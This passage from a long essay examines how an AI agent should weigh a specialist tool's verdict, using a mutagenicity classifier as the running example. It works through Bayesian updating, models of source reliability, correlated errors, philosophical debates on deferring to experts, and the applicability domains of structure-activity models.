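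A "non-mutagenic" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.15/0.90, or one-sixth, and lowers the first molecule's probability of being mutagenic from 0.30 to 0.07. *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) gives the general formula for several sources that err independently and have the same hit rate and false-alarm rate. In odds form, the agent multiplies the prior odds by one likelihood ratio for each report. If two such classifiers both return "mutagenic", the molecule's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.97.

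If one classifier flags the molecule and the other clears it, the agent ends at a probability of 0.38. The verdicts don't quite cancel, because a flag multiplies the odds by 8.5 and a clearance divides them by only 6. The guideline on drug impurities offers no specific strategy for this conflict. Bayes' rule provides one, as long as the two tools make their mistakes independently. Running the same classifier twice adds no evidence, because it will return the same verdict.

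Jäger reports an argument of Dormandy's that an expert's word together with a good reason of your own supports a claim better than the expert's word alone. If an agent becomes more confident in the expert's answer when its own view agrees, it must become less confident when its own view conflicts. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the specialist was right 85% of the time overall, 92% when the agent agreed and 71% when it disagreed. An agent that accepts the specialist's answers with 92% confidence on agreement and 85% on disagreement will be about 90% confident on average but right only 85% of the time.

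### From a track record to a likelihood ratio

The 0.85 and 0.10 used so far are estimates from a limited number of molecules. Suppose the test set held 20 mutagens and 20 non-mutagens, and the classifier flagged 17 of the mutagens and two of the non-mutagens.

Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a rate with a Beta distribution. An agent that starts with a uniform prior, considering every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, moves to Beta(18, 4) after 17 successes and three failures. The two parameters are the counts of successes and failures, each plus one. The mean of this distribution is 18/22, or about 0.82, a little below the raw 0.85. The distribution is wide, with its middle 95% running from about 0.64 to 0.95.

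The same treatment turns two false alarms in 20 into Beta(3, 19), with a mean of 0.14. The agent should therefore use a likelihood ratio of 0.82/0.14, which is 6 before rounding, instead of 8.5. That raises the molecule's probability from 0.30 to 0.72. With ten times as many test molecules and the same proportions, the ratio would be 8.1 and the probability 0.78 again, so having a record on 40 molecules instead of 400 lowers the result by about six percentage points. Most of the difference comes from the false-alarm rate, which is the denominator of the ratio and changes a lot with one false alarm more or less. If the classifier had raised no false alarms in 20 tries, the raw likelihood ratio would be infinite and a single verdict would make the agent certain, whereas the Beta estimate would give a ratio of 18.

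The uniform prior is generous here, putting this classifier's sensitivity at 0.82. If an agent instead treated the 57% average sensitivity in the last Japanese batch as worth 20 earlier test cases, its estimate would be 0.71. Twenty is a guess at how much one classifier resembles another, but an agent that knows how such tools usually perform should use that knowledge when a new one has good results from only a small test set.

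### When nobody has measured the source

Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, call an estimate of reliability outcome-based when it compares a source's past reports with what turned out to be true. A pregnancy test can be judged this way because people eventually find out whether it was right. Many sources have no such record, so an agent can instead use expectation-based estimation, which judges a source by how plausible its reports are.

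The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann built the simplest model of this. A source is either reliable or unreliable. A reliable source always reports the truth. An unreliable one might as well be tossing a coin, and it makes a positive report with probability a, which Bovens and Hartmann call the randomisation parameter, whatever the facts are. The agent starts with a credence h in the claim and a credence r that the source is reliable. After a positive report, both change:

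new credence in the claim = h(r + (1 − r)a) / [h(r + (1 − r)a) + (1 − h)(1 − r)a]

new credence that the source is reliable = hr / [hr + (1 − r)a]

With r = 0.8 and a = 0.5, the likelihood ratio of a positive report is 0.9/0.1 = 9, close to the 8.5 of the running example. What happens to the source is new:

| Credence in the claim before | Credence in the claim after | Credence that the source is reliable after (0.80 before) |
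|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

A coin makes positive reports half the time, while a reliable source makes them as often as claims of that kind are true. A positive report on an improbable claim is therefore evidence that it came from the coin. After a positive report, the agent's trust in the source falls if it had given the claim a probability below one half, and rises if that probability was above one half.

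The total evidence view can handle the absurd cases that trouble preemption without a special rule about when to stop regarding someone as an authority. If a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, the patient can use one calculation to update on both the claim and the doctor's reliability. The claim remains almost as improbable as it was, and the patient's estimate of the doctor's reliability falls sharply. When a claim is merely surprising, the same calculation moves the agent most of the way towards the source's view.

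People weigh claims in roughly this way. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) gave volunteers short claims, such as "One of the best remedies against a severe cough is valium", and attributed them to either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. The volunteers gave a claim more weight when the source seemed more reliable. Without being prompted, they also revised their opinion of the source according to how expected the claim was.

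For a classifier, though, the model lowers trust far too sharply. After one flag on a molecule with a 0.01 prior probability of being harmful, the agent's trust stands at 0.07, so a flag on the next molecule would raise the probability that it is harmful only from 0.30 to 0.33. This happens because, in the model, a reliable source never makes a mistake, so a source that reports both that a claim is true and that it is false must be answering at random. But a real classifier with a false-alarm rate of 10% will flag many harmless molecules even when it works as its developers intended.

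Mixing the two approaches easily fixes this. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that the classifier works as it did on its test set, catching 85% of mutagens and wrongly flagging 10% of other molecules. The other 5% covers the possibility that something has gone wrong and the output is a coin toss. If the classifier flags the molecule that the agent gave a 0.01 probability of being mutagenic, the agent's confidence that the classifier is working falls from 0.95 to 0.80. If the classifier then flags the next molecule, the agent's probability that this one is mutagenic still rises from 0.30 to 0.65. The numbers are invented, but the behaviour is much closer to what a sensible chemist would do after one strange result.

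The philosopher Erik Olsson proposed a different model, in which reliability is a matter of degree. The agent holds a probability distribution over how often the source is right, from never to always. If the agent starts with a Beta(9, 1) distribution, its average trust is 0.90, and a positive report raises a claim's probability from 0.30 to 0.79, as in the table. But the flag on the molecule with a prior of 0.01 lowers the agent's trust only from 0.90 to 0.83, while the Bovens-Hartmann agent's trust, on the same scale, falls from 0.90 to 0.54.

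Olsson's model also allows for a source that is wrong more often than chance, which Merdes and colleagues call anti-reliable. They give the example of a measuring instrument with its scale reversed, so that it reads "hot" when it is cold. A classifier would have the same fault if its developer coded 1 as "safe" but the agent assumed that 1 meant "mutagenic". An agent that knew about the swap could learn as much from this classifier as from a correctly coded one. Bovens and Hartmann's basic model excludes anti-reliable sources, because its worst source answers at random.

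Merdes and colleagues tested whether either kind of agent could discover a source's reliability without outside help. Each simulated agent started with a credence of 0.5 in a claim and an average trust of two-thirds in a source, then received ten reports on the claim from that source. The source's true accuracy varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, with 1,000 runs for each combination of accuracy and base rate. The researchers compared both kinds of agent with an agent that never changed its trust and an ideal agent that knew the source's true accuracy.

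The Bovens-Hartmann agent and the Olsson agent ended up almost equally accurate, and neither did much better than the agent that never updated its trust. All three did badly with anti-reliable sources, even the Olsson agent, which could represent such a source. This happens because an agent that begins by mildly trusting a consistent liar hears ten reports that agree with each other, believes them, and concludes that the source is excellent. Starting out neutral doesn't help Olsson's agent, because with an average trust of exactly 0.5 it learns nothing from any report.

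Giving the agents the claim's true base rate helped less than one would expect. With this information, the Olsson agent's trust came close to the source's real accuracy when the base rate was very high or very low. But its credence in the claim improved only modestly, and with very reliable sources and extreme base rates, its credence was worse than without the information because the agent's expectations outweighed the reports.

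Merdes and colleagues call this the bootstrapping problem and conclude that nobody has solved it. The order of evidence also causes a problem in these models. If the agent updates its belief in the claim and its trust in the source after each report, then treats the two as independent, its final answer depends on the order in which the reports arrived. Processing all the reports together removes this effect, but Merdes and colleagues argue that the agent's initial trust then determines the weight of every report, and the agent never really uses what it learns about the source.

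The bootstrapping problem is serious for a general model that calls an undocumented tool, because the model can judge the tool only by its own opinion, which is what it wanted the tool to check. If the molecule at 0.01 really was a mutagen, the Bovens-Hartmann agent dismissed the classifier because of a correct prediction. Testing the classifier on a small number of molecules with known laboratory results avoids this problem. The estimate from the 40 test molecules above is rough, but its roughness is visible and it doesn't depend on the agent's prior opinions. Medical tests are judged the same way, as Merdes and colleagues point out. Users rely on the trials that got the test onto the market and don't try to learn its accuracy from their own experience.

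### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the odds by 8.5 is correct only if the classifier's usual hit rate and false-alarm rate also hold for molecules that look to the agent the way this one does. They may not, and then the agent risks counting the same evidence twice, as Grundmann warned.

Here is how that would work in the running example. Suppose the agent's 0.30 comes entirely from noticing a suspicious chemical fragment, and the classifier reacts to the same fragment. In a group of 1,000 molecules with the Japanese share of mutagens, the numbers might be these:

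| | Mutagens | Mutagens the classifier flags | Non-mutagens | Non-mutagens the classifier flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the fragment | 73 | 73 | 171 | 51 |
| Without the fragment | 71 | 49 | 685 | 35 |
| All molecules | 144 | 122 | 856 | 86 |

The bottom row shows the classifier's usual record, a sensitivity of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, which gives a flag a likelihood ratio of 8.5. The top row covers the 244 molecules with the fragment. Of these, 73 are mutagens, so the agent's credence before the flag is 0.30. But the false-alarm rate among these molecules is 30%, so the likelihood ratio of a flag is only 3.3. After a flag, the agent's credence should rise to 73 out of 124, or 0.59. An agent that used 8.5 would arrive at 0.78 and be overconfident.

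Full deference also gives 0.59 on this group of molecules. Once the classifier has flagged a molecule, the fragment makes almost no difference, because 49 of the 84 flagged molecules without it (0.58) are mutagens too. The classifier's verdict can therefore replace the agent's reason in this case. If the 0.30 had come instead from a published test on a sister compound, which the classifier never saw and which is unrelated to the classifier's mistakes, 0.78 would be correct and 0.59 too low. A project that drops any compound above 0.75 would therefore keep this one if the agent's opinion came from the fragment and drop it if the opinion came from the test.

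Jäger doubts that there is a double-counting problem. If you believe something for a reason, and then learn that an authority believes it partly for the same reason, you have learned a new fact, and he finds it hard to see why that fact couldn't add support. He is right that the flag and the fragment are different facts, and in the table the flag raises the agent's probability from 0.30 to 0.59. But adding the flag at full strength would be double counting. An agent avoids this by using the likelihood ratio for molecules with the fragment, which it needs a test set that records the fragment to estimate.

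### How much weight to give two overlapping estimates

Overlap is easier to handle exactly when the question has a number for an answer. Suppose an agent and a specialist both estimate a compound's solubility, and neither is too high or too low on average. The specialist's errors have a standard deviation of s and the agent's have a standard deviation of t. Their errors have a correlation of c, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The agent combines the estimates by giving the specialist's a weight of w and its own a weight of 1 − w. The variance of the combined error, its average squared size, is

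w²s² + (1 − w)²t² + 2w(1 − w)cst.

To find the best weight, take the slope of this expression with respect to w and set it to zero. The result is

w = (t² − cst) / (s² + t² − 2cst).

Now let the specialist be twice as precise as the agent, with s = 1 and t = 2. The best weight becomes (4 − 2c)/(5 − 4c), and it changes quickly with the correlation:

| Correlation of errors | Specialist's weight | Agent's own weight | Variance of the combined error |
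|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.80 |

With unrelated errors, the agent's own estimate deserves a fifth of the weight and cuts the variance by 20%, even though it is far less precise than the specialist's. At a correlation of 0.5 it deserves nothing, and the best policy is full deference. The general condition follows from setting w to 1 in the formula, which gives cst = s², or

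c = s/t.

Full deference is optimal exactly when the correlation between the specialist's and the agent's errors equals the ratio of the specialist's error standard deviation to the agent's. At that point, the agent's estimate is just the specialist's estimate plus noise unrelated to the specialist's error.

Above that correlation, the agent's weight is negative. At 0.8, the agent tends to err in the same direction as the specialist, but 1.6 times as far. If the specialist's estimate is 3.0 and the agent's is 4.0, both are probably too high, and the best combined estimate is about 2.7. Acting on this without a lot of data would be rash, because it means moving away from the agent's own estimate and past the specialist's.

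A small amount of overconfidence does little harm, but the margin is narrow. The variance of the combined estimate is a quadratic function of the weight the agent gives its own estimate, so the agent does better than full deference as long as that weight is positive and less than twice the optimal weight. If the agent's and specialist's errors are uncorrelated, the limit is 0.4. At a correlation of 0.3, it falls to about 0.21. Weighting the two estimates equally is worse than full deference in both cases. Worsnip's practical argument for always deferring is correct for an agent that can't keep its weight within these limits.

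To find the window, the agent needs to know the correlation. Estimating it requires past cases in which the specialist and the agent both made estimates and someone later measured the answer. With 20 such cases and a true correlation of 0.5, the estimated correlation will typically be off by about 0.17, which is enough to make it hard to tell whether the agent deserves a tenth of the weight or none.

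Overlap also limits what an agent can gain by consulting more tools. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that when estimates have jointly normal errors, a set of dependent sources is only as informative as some smaller number of independent ones. If all the sources are equally precise and each pair of errors has the same correlation c, averaging n of them gives as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent sources. Ten solubility models with a correlation of 0.5 are as informative as 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand would still be less informative than two. Models trained on the same published measurements will often have correlated errors. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* merges whole distributions instead of single estimates, and its results are also quite sensitive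 to how dependent the sources are.

The formula removes much of the disagreement between the preemption and total evidence views. The error of Grundmann's pupil Sara is Einstein's error plus noise, so the total evidence view gives her opinion zero weight, as Grundmann recommends. Defenders of the total evidence view tend to use examples where the layperson has something the expert lacks, such as Bocheński's calculations. In those cases the two people's errors are less correlated, and the layperson's weight is above zero. Both sides could accept the formula and disagree only about which correlation is typical. For narrow software tools with a fixed list of inputs, the total evidence side has the stronger case on that question.

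Jäger mentions unpublished work with Nicholas Shackel, according to which Bayesian updating conflicts with preemption except in special cases, so preemption can't be a general rule even if it often gives the right answer. Its defenders can reply by narrowing the word "authority". Constantin and Grundmann imagine an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye tonight, and a layperson who looks up at a clear sky and sees nothing. They agree that she may rely on what she sees, because the astronomer is no longer the authority on that question. Jäger finds this odd, since by the same logic the astronomer would also lose his authority if she saw the comet. A Bayesian doesn't need to decide who the authority is. Looking at the sky is very strong evidence about whether a comet is visible, and a laboratory test on a molecule that a classifier has flagged is very strong evidence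 about whether the classifier was right.

### Weighted deference and the specialist's own probability

Weighted deference addresses Elga's worry about picking bad advisors by scaling deference to the agent's confidence in the specialist. The agent averages the specialist's probability with its own, weighting the specialist's by its credence that the specialist is in the better position to judge. If the agent is 90% sure of that, it combines the 0.59 that the classifier's record supports with its own 0.30 and gets 0.56. If it is completely sure, it gets 0.59, which is full deference.

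The averaging rule is easy to apply, and it's right when the agent and the specialist have looked at the same evidence and the agent doesn't know which of them has read it correctly. The truth is then probably near one opinion or the other, and an average hedges between them. But an average always falls between the two numbers it combines. In the running example, the agent's 0.30 is above the share of mutagens in the group, so it is mild evidence that the molecule is dangerous, and the classifier's flag is strong evidence of the same thing. If the two are independent, the combined probability is 0.78, which no weighted average of 0.30 and 0.59 can produce. An agent that can't tell how much its own reading overlaps with the classifier's should choose a probability between 0.59 and 0.78.

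When a specialist returns a probability and not just a word, the agent can treat the number as evidence, an approach Bayesian statisticians call supra-Bayesianism. The agent treats "the specialist reported 0.80" as an observation and asks how probable that report is if the claim is true and if it is false. Suppose a classifier gives scores close to 0.80 to 12% of mutagens and 2% of non-mutagens. A score of 0.80 then has a likelihood ratio of 6, which raises the agent's probability that a compound is a mutagen from 0.30 to 0.72. The score could be on any scale, because the agent uses only how often it occurs among mutagens and among non-mutagens. The same method corrects Alice's 75% forecast of rain to 70%, and it would tell the agent to treat the other forecaster's 60% as certain rain.

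Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, argues that real people can't follow the supra-Bayesian method. His example is a weather app that unexpectedly shows a 30% chance of a hurricane in London on Thursday. To respond in the supra-Bayesian way, you would need to have decided in advance how likely the app was to report exactly 30% if a hurricane was coming and if it wasn't, and to have done the same for every other number, claim and expert. You would also need a prior opinion about the chance of a hurricane in London, which most people have never considered. Roussos adds two objections that would apply even to someone with unlimited time. Your answer depends on your own ignorant prior, which it seems reasonable to discard when you have a good forecast. And the 30% affects your credence only through how surprising you find the report.

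The complaint about effort is much weaker for software. A classifier that returns one of two words needs only a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, which anyone with a test set can measure. A tool that returns a score needs a table of perhaps ten rows. The complaint about ignorant priors is stronger, but it depends on the prior. Someone who knows nothing about hurricanes should start from how often they strike London, which is a valuable prior. A confident guess without evidence, such as a language model's hallucinated recollection of a related compound, deserves distrust.

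In Roussos's own proposal, the agent sets its credence to the expert's number and then adjusts its other beliefs to fit, using a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. The fact that the expert reported the number doesn't enter the calculation. Suppose the agent adopts 0.59 as its credence that the molecule is mutagenic, and thinks the project will run late with probability 0.9 if it is and 0.2 if it isn't. Its credence that the project will run late becomes 0.59 × 0.9 + 0.41 × 0.2, or about 0.61. This is full deference. It takes little computation, and Roussos intends it for policymakers who have good reason to trust their experts.

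Deference cannot handle two experts who disagree, as Roussos acknowledges. If a rule-based tool puts a molecule at 0.59 and a statistical tool puts it at 0.10, an agent that defers to each in turn will finish with the number from whichever tool it called last.

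## The case for deferring only inside the validity domain

Full deference and Bayesian weighing both rely on the classifier's sensitivity of 0.85 and specificity of 0.90, which its developers measured on one test set. Suppose that set held mostly small industrial chemicals, and the agent's molecule is a peptide, a chain of amino acids. The true figures for peptides could be much lower, and then both policies give a wrong answer, however carefully the agent applies them.

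The third view is that an agent should defer only when the case lies inside the specialist's validity domain, which chemists call the applicability domain. The agent trusts the classifier because it got most past molecules right, but that is a reason to expect a correct verdict on a new molecule only if the new one resembles the old ones in whatever affects the classifier's mistakes. Otherwise, the agent has little more reason to believe the verdict than if nobody had ever tested the classifier.

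Raz's track record argument already includes this condition, because it starts from a range of questions on which the authority makes fewer mistakes. But it gives no method for finding that range, and with software, finding it is most of the work. The domain argument also has a gap, because it shows only that the agent doesn't know how well the classifier does on peptides, not that the classifier does badly on them.

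### How novices judge experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman studied the same problem with human experts in *Experts* (2001). He considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has no reliable opinion of his own on the subject. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use, and some apply to predictors better than others.

| Evidence | With human experts | With a predictor |
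|---|---|---|
| Arguments | One expert answers every objection and the other never does | Nothing, if the tool returns one word; some rule-based tools show the fragment behind an alert |
| Agreement | Other experts take the same side | Other tools return the same verdict |
| Appraisals | Degrees, ratings by other experts | Validation by someone other than the developer |
| Interests | Who pays the expert | Who chose the test set |
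| Track record | Past answers that proved right | Past outputs that proved right |

Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, and Goldman gives a proof. Suppose expert X believes a claim and expert Y then agrees. Y's agreement supports the claim only if

P(Y agrees | X believes it, and it is true) > P(Y agrees | X believes it, and it is false).

A follower who always agrees with a guru, whether the guru is right or wrong, adds no evidence by agreeing. The same is true of a follower who agrees 80% of the time regardless of the truth. Two classifiers trained on the same Ames results can come close to this. If the second flags 90% of the mutagens that the first flagged, but also 80% of the first one's false alarms, its agreement multiplies the odds that a compound is a mutagen by only 1.125. That raises the agent's credence from 0.78 to 0.80, whereas a fully independent second flag would raise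 it to 0.97.

The makers of a specialist predictor have interests that can affect how they test it. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A vendor who picks the test molecules can make a classifier look better than it is without falsifying anything.

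Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of all. He points out that a novice who can't judge an expert's claim today may be able to judge it later. Few people now can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a laboratory test can show whether a mutagenicity classifier's prediction was right. A juror can't compile an expert witness's record, but anyone can rerun a classifier on thousands of molecules with known results.

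*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes assessing a disputed issue from assessing the people who testify about it, and describes assessing the issue as hopeless for a novice. A general model is better placed than a novice because it usually knows something about the issue. But it still needs the specialist's track record, and an astronomer's record of predicting fifty eclipses is no evidence of skill at predicting earthquakes.

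### Experts outside their field

Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses the title phrase for the fault of experts who pass judgement outside their own field. His leading example is Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in chemistry and later promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Ballantyne holds that an expert needs enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it, and a trespasser may lack either or both.

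The distinction is useful for software. A classifier may do badly on peptides because its training set had none, and adding some would fix that. Or it may describe molecules in a way that leaves out something important about peptides, such as how they fold, in which case more data won't help much.

Ballantyne argues that experts who realise they have strayed outside their field have a reason to lower their confidence. A classifier that returns only a one-word label gives no sign of lower confidence. It will label a peptide, a dye or a misprinted structure even when these are outside its validity domain, so the agent has to check the input itself.

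Watson (2022), in *Epistemic neighbors*, replies to Ballantyne that the boundaries between fields are only rough indicators of competence. He describes a blood specialist who disagrees with a cancer specialist's plan for a bone marrow transplant because the patient can't get the nutrition that a transplant requires. The blood specialist claims no expertise in cancer, and Watson doesn't think this is trespassing. By the same reasoning, a classifier with no peptides in its training data might still judge a peptide well if the peptide's only worrying feature is a fragment the classifier has learned from hundreds of other molecules.

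The law offers a way to treat trespassing as a matter of degree. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, argues that an expert witness's trespassing gives jurors a reason to lower their confidence in the witness's claims, though other evidence can outweigh that reason. His example is the trial of Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV who spat on a guard in 1988. A jury convicted Weeks of attempted murder, which in Texas requires an act that could have caused death, although saliva does not transmit HIV.

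Four people testified as experts on HIV. A psychologist and an orthopaedic surgeon both said that a person could catch it from spit. An infectious-disease physician, who had no recorded research on HIV, called the chance low "but certainly not zero". The only defence witness, who directed a research programme on HIV, knew of nobody who had ever caught it from saliva alone. The testimony was better when the witness's expertise was closer to HIV, but the infectious-disease physician, whom most people would place inside the field, still misled the jury. Satta picked this trial to illustrate his point, and one trial can't establish a pattern, but both observations also hold when the expert is a classifier.

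### Lange's rule

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, turns these ideas into a rule for people who use AI systems. The user should defer by default to a system with an established advantage, and should withhold or reconsider deference on any of four grounds:

- *Domain mismatch.* The claim lies outside the system's validated domain.
- *Reliability undermining.* Evidence suggests systematic bias or recurring errors.
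- *Conflicting authority.* A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- *Novel evidence.* The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange worries that AI systems lack the signs that help us spot a bad human expert, such as hesitation, self-doubt or visibly faulty reasoning. He also hopes that the rule will keep doctors and engineers from losing their skills, since they must stay alert for the four grounds. That benefit doesn't clearly carry over when the user is a model, because calling a tool doesn't weaken a model's abilities. The grounds about evidence apply equally to models and doctors.

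Lange presents the rule as a total evidence view, but in practice it is closer to preemption with exceptions. If none of the four grounds applies, the user defers. If one does, the rule doesn't specify what to believe. Lange suggests either giving the system the missing information and asking again, or weighing the user's reasoning against the system's conclusion. A mutagenicity classifier can't take a published report on a sister compound as input, so the user can only weigh their reasoning from the report against the classifier's prediction.

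Novel evidence is the hardest ground to apply to narrow predictors, because almost any agent knows something that a structure-only classifier did not consider, even if only the molecule's name. A strict reading of the rule would almost never allow deference to such a tool. Ballantyne's example of a mechanic suggests a more sensible reading. The mechanic has two reliable tests for an engine fault, one taking five minutes and the other several hours. After running the quick test, the mechanic can reasonably believe its result without running the long one. The extra evidence matters only to the extent that it would be likely to change the answer.

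Lange accepts that few current systems would qualify for deference under his account, which requires sustained accuracy, continuing checks and some way for users to detect the four grounds. He thinks narrow medical imaging tools come close. Mutagenicity classifiers are another good candidate, because chemists have argued about these classifiers' validity domains for decades.

### How to tell whether a case is inside

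Regulators turned the validity domain into a formal requirement. The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) covers models that predict a chemical's effects from its structure. Under its five principles, a model should have a defined endpoint (the effect it predicts), an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, measures of how well it fits and predicts, and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism.

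In the report on its own Ames predictor, the software company ACD/Labs concludes from such principles that a valid model gives a reliable result for any chemical within its domain. This strong conclusion treats domain membership as a yes-or-no matter. More recently, the OECD (2023) published separate checklists for models, single predictions and results that combine several predictions, so an assessor can approve a model and still reject one of its outputs.

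This argument doesn't settle how to measure whether an input falls inside the validity domain. *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues, 2012) starts from the premise that predictions are generally reliable only for chemicals structurally similar to the training set. But there are several ways to measure similarity, and they can disagree about the same molecule.

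The crudest method uses descriptors, which are numbers computed from a molecule's structure, such as its weight or number of rings. A molecule counts as inside the domain if each of its descriptors lies between the lowest and highest values in the training set. But this can admit molecules with combinations of values that the training set lacks. If the training molecules were either light and water-soluble or heavy and greasy, a heavy, water-soluble molecule would still pass. Trimming the extremes makes the test too strict. With 50 unrelated descriptors, cutting off the most extreme 1% of values for each excludes about 40% of ordinary molecules.

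A better method measures how similar a molecule is to the nearest training molecule. Chemists often reduce each molecule to a fingerprint, a list of the small substructures it contains. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of substructures they share divided by the number found in at least one of them. If one has 40, the other has 50 and they share 30, the similarity is 30/60, or 0.5. Someone still has to choose a cutoff, and two molecules can score as very similar despite an important difference. For example, adding a nitro group to a ring in a big molecule changes few of its substructures, but nitro groups on such rings are a well-known warning sign for mutagenicity.

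Ensemble disagreement helps judge whether to trust a prediction without explicitly measuring the input's distance from the training data. The developer fits many models to random samples of that data and measures how much their answers differ. In a random forest, the models are decision trees, and Guo and Ding used 300 of them. A 155 to 145 vote is a good reason for doubt. A 290 to 10 vote is less reassuring than it seems, because all the trees learned from the same molecules and can be wrong together. A decision tree also assigns every input, however unusual, to one of the groups it formed in training, and many trees may put an unusual molecule in the same wrong group.

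Conformal prediction comes with a mathematical guarantee. The developer holds back, say, 99 molecules with known Ames results and records the probability the classifier gave to the wrong answer for each. The 90th smallest of these numbers, say 0.70, becomes the threshold. For a new molecule, the agent discards an answer if the classifier gives the opposite answer a probability above 0.70. If the classifier gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.80, the agent discards "non-mutagenic", because if that were true, the classifier would have given 0.80 to the wrong answer. If the probability is 0.55, the agent keeps both answers, and the classifier's prediction doesn't settle the question.

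The surviving answers include the true one at least 90% of the time, whatever the classifier's faults, provided that the new molecule is like another random draw from the pool that supplied the 99. The guarantee therefore depends on the molecule being inside the domain, and it doesn't cover a peptide if the pool had no peptides. The 90% is also an average over all molecules. With 14.4% mutagens, as among the Japanese chemicals, a method could reach 90% by including the true answer for about 97% of the non-mutagens and only 49% of the mutagens. Developers can fix this by setting a separate threshold for each class, if they have enough mutagens.

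Finally, the specialist's own confidence score is useful only to the extent that it is calibrated. Guo and Ding measured the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. On toxicity tasks, the median gap was 0.022 for conventional small models, 0.094 for neural networks that read a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds, and 0.142 for those that read it as a string of text. Yet on the test molecules furthest from the training data, the text-reading models came first more often than any other type, in 40.4% of comparisons. Part of that lead came from scoring them at the point in training where they performed best. Even so, a specialist can rank unfamiliar molecules well while its confidence scores give poor warning of its errors on them.

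In the running example, the classifier returns only a word, so the agent has no score, vote count or conformal set. If the developers published their training molecules, the agent can compute the new molecule's similarity to the nearest one. Otherwise, it has to use whatever ranges the documentation gives.

### A molecule near the edge

Suppose the classifier's sensitivity and specificity both drop to 0.60 for molecules outside its domain. It then flags 60% of mutagens and 40% of non-mutagens, so the likelihood ratio of a flag is 1.5, compared with 8.5 inside the domain. By Bayes' rule, a flag raises the agent's credence that the molecule is mutagenic from 0.30 to 0.39, whereas inside the domain it would raise it to 0.78.

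Often the agent won't know which side of the boundary the molecule is on. Let m be its probability that the molecule is inside. The likelihood ratio of a flag is then

(0.85m + 0.60(1 − m)) / (0.10m + 0.40(1 − m)).

If m is 0.5, this is 0.725/0.25, or 2.9, and the credence is 0.55. The table gives other values and the result if the classifier clears the molecule.

| Probability of being inside | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Credence after "mutagenic" | Credence after "non-mutagenic" |
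|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| 0.90 | 6.3 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 4.5 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 2.9 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The credence changes smoothly with m, and there is no cutoff at which the agent should stop using the verdict. Membership is therefore evidence about how reliable the verdict is, and a rule that switches deference on or off is an approximation. The approximation is worst when m is near the middle of its range, where the rule gives either 0.78 or the agent's original 0.30, although the right credence is 0.55.

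If the molecule was equally likely to be inside or outside the domain before the flag, the answer is lower than the simple average of 0.78 and 0.39, which is about 0.59. The flag is evidence about whether the molecule is inside. The classifier raises more false alarms outside its domain, where it flags 46% of molecules, compared with 32.5% inside. A flag therefore lowers the agent's probability that the molecule is inside from 0.50 to 0.41.

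The Brier score, where lower is better, measures how much an agent loses if it can only trust the classifier fully or ignore it. Without a verdict, the agent's estimate of 0.30 has an expected score of 0.210. Using the verdict properly lowers this to 0.097 inside the domain but only to 0.203 outside, so ignoring the classifier outside the domain loses almost nothing. Treating an outside molecule as an inside one loses far more, with a score of 0.287, which is worse than answering 0.5 to everything. When a molecule is equally likely to be inside or outside, the average score is 0.192 with full trust in the published figures, 0.210 with the classifier ignored, and 0.168 with the graded calculation. On these numbers, an agent limited to full trust or none should trust the published figures when m, the probability that the molecule is inside the domain, is above about 0.41.

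The calculation makes two independence assumptions. The first, that the molecule is as likely to be mutagenic inside the domain as outside it, matters little here. If the agent's credence were 0.10 for an inside molecule and 0.50 for an outside one, still averaging 0.30, the answer would move only from 0.55 to 0.57. The second assumption matters more. It is that, on each side of the boundary, the agent's reasons for its 0.30 are unrelated to the classifier's mistakes. If the agent and the classifier both based their answers on the same chemical fragment, the 0.78 in the top row and the credences below it are all too high. Chemistry that is unfamiliar to the classifier may also be thinly covered in the literature that the general model learned from. The agent's 0.30 then deserves less confidence for the same reason the classifier's verdict does.

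### Does distance predict error?

Guo and Ding tested every method on three splits of the data, each placing the test molecules further from the training data than the last. They first split the molecules at random. Then they kept molecules with the same core skeleton together, so that no test molecule shared a skeleton with a training molecule. Finally, they clustered molecules with similar fingerprints and held out whole clusters. They report the similarity between test molecules and their nearest training molecules for one task, the inhibition of EGFR, a protein that cancer drugs target.

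| Split | Average similarity to nearest training molecule (EGFR) | Conventional small models' average score on 17 toxicity tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.80 | 0.635 |
| New skeletons | 0.70 | 0.563 |
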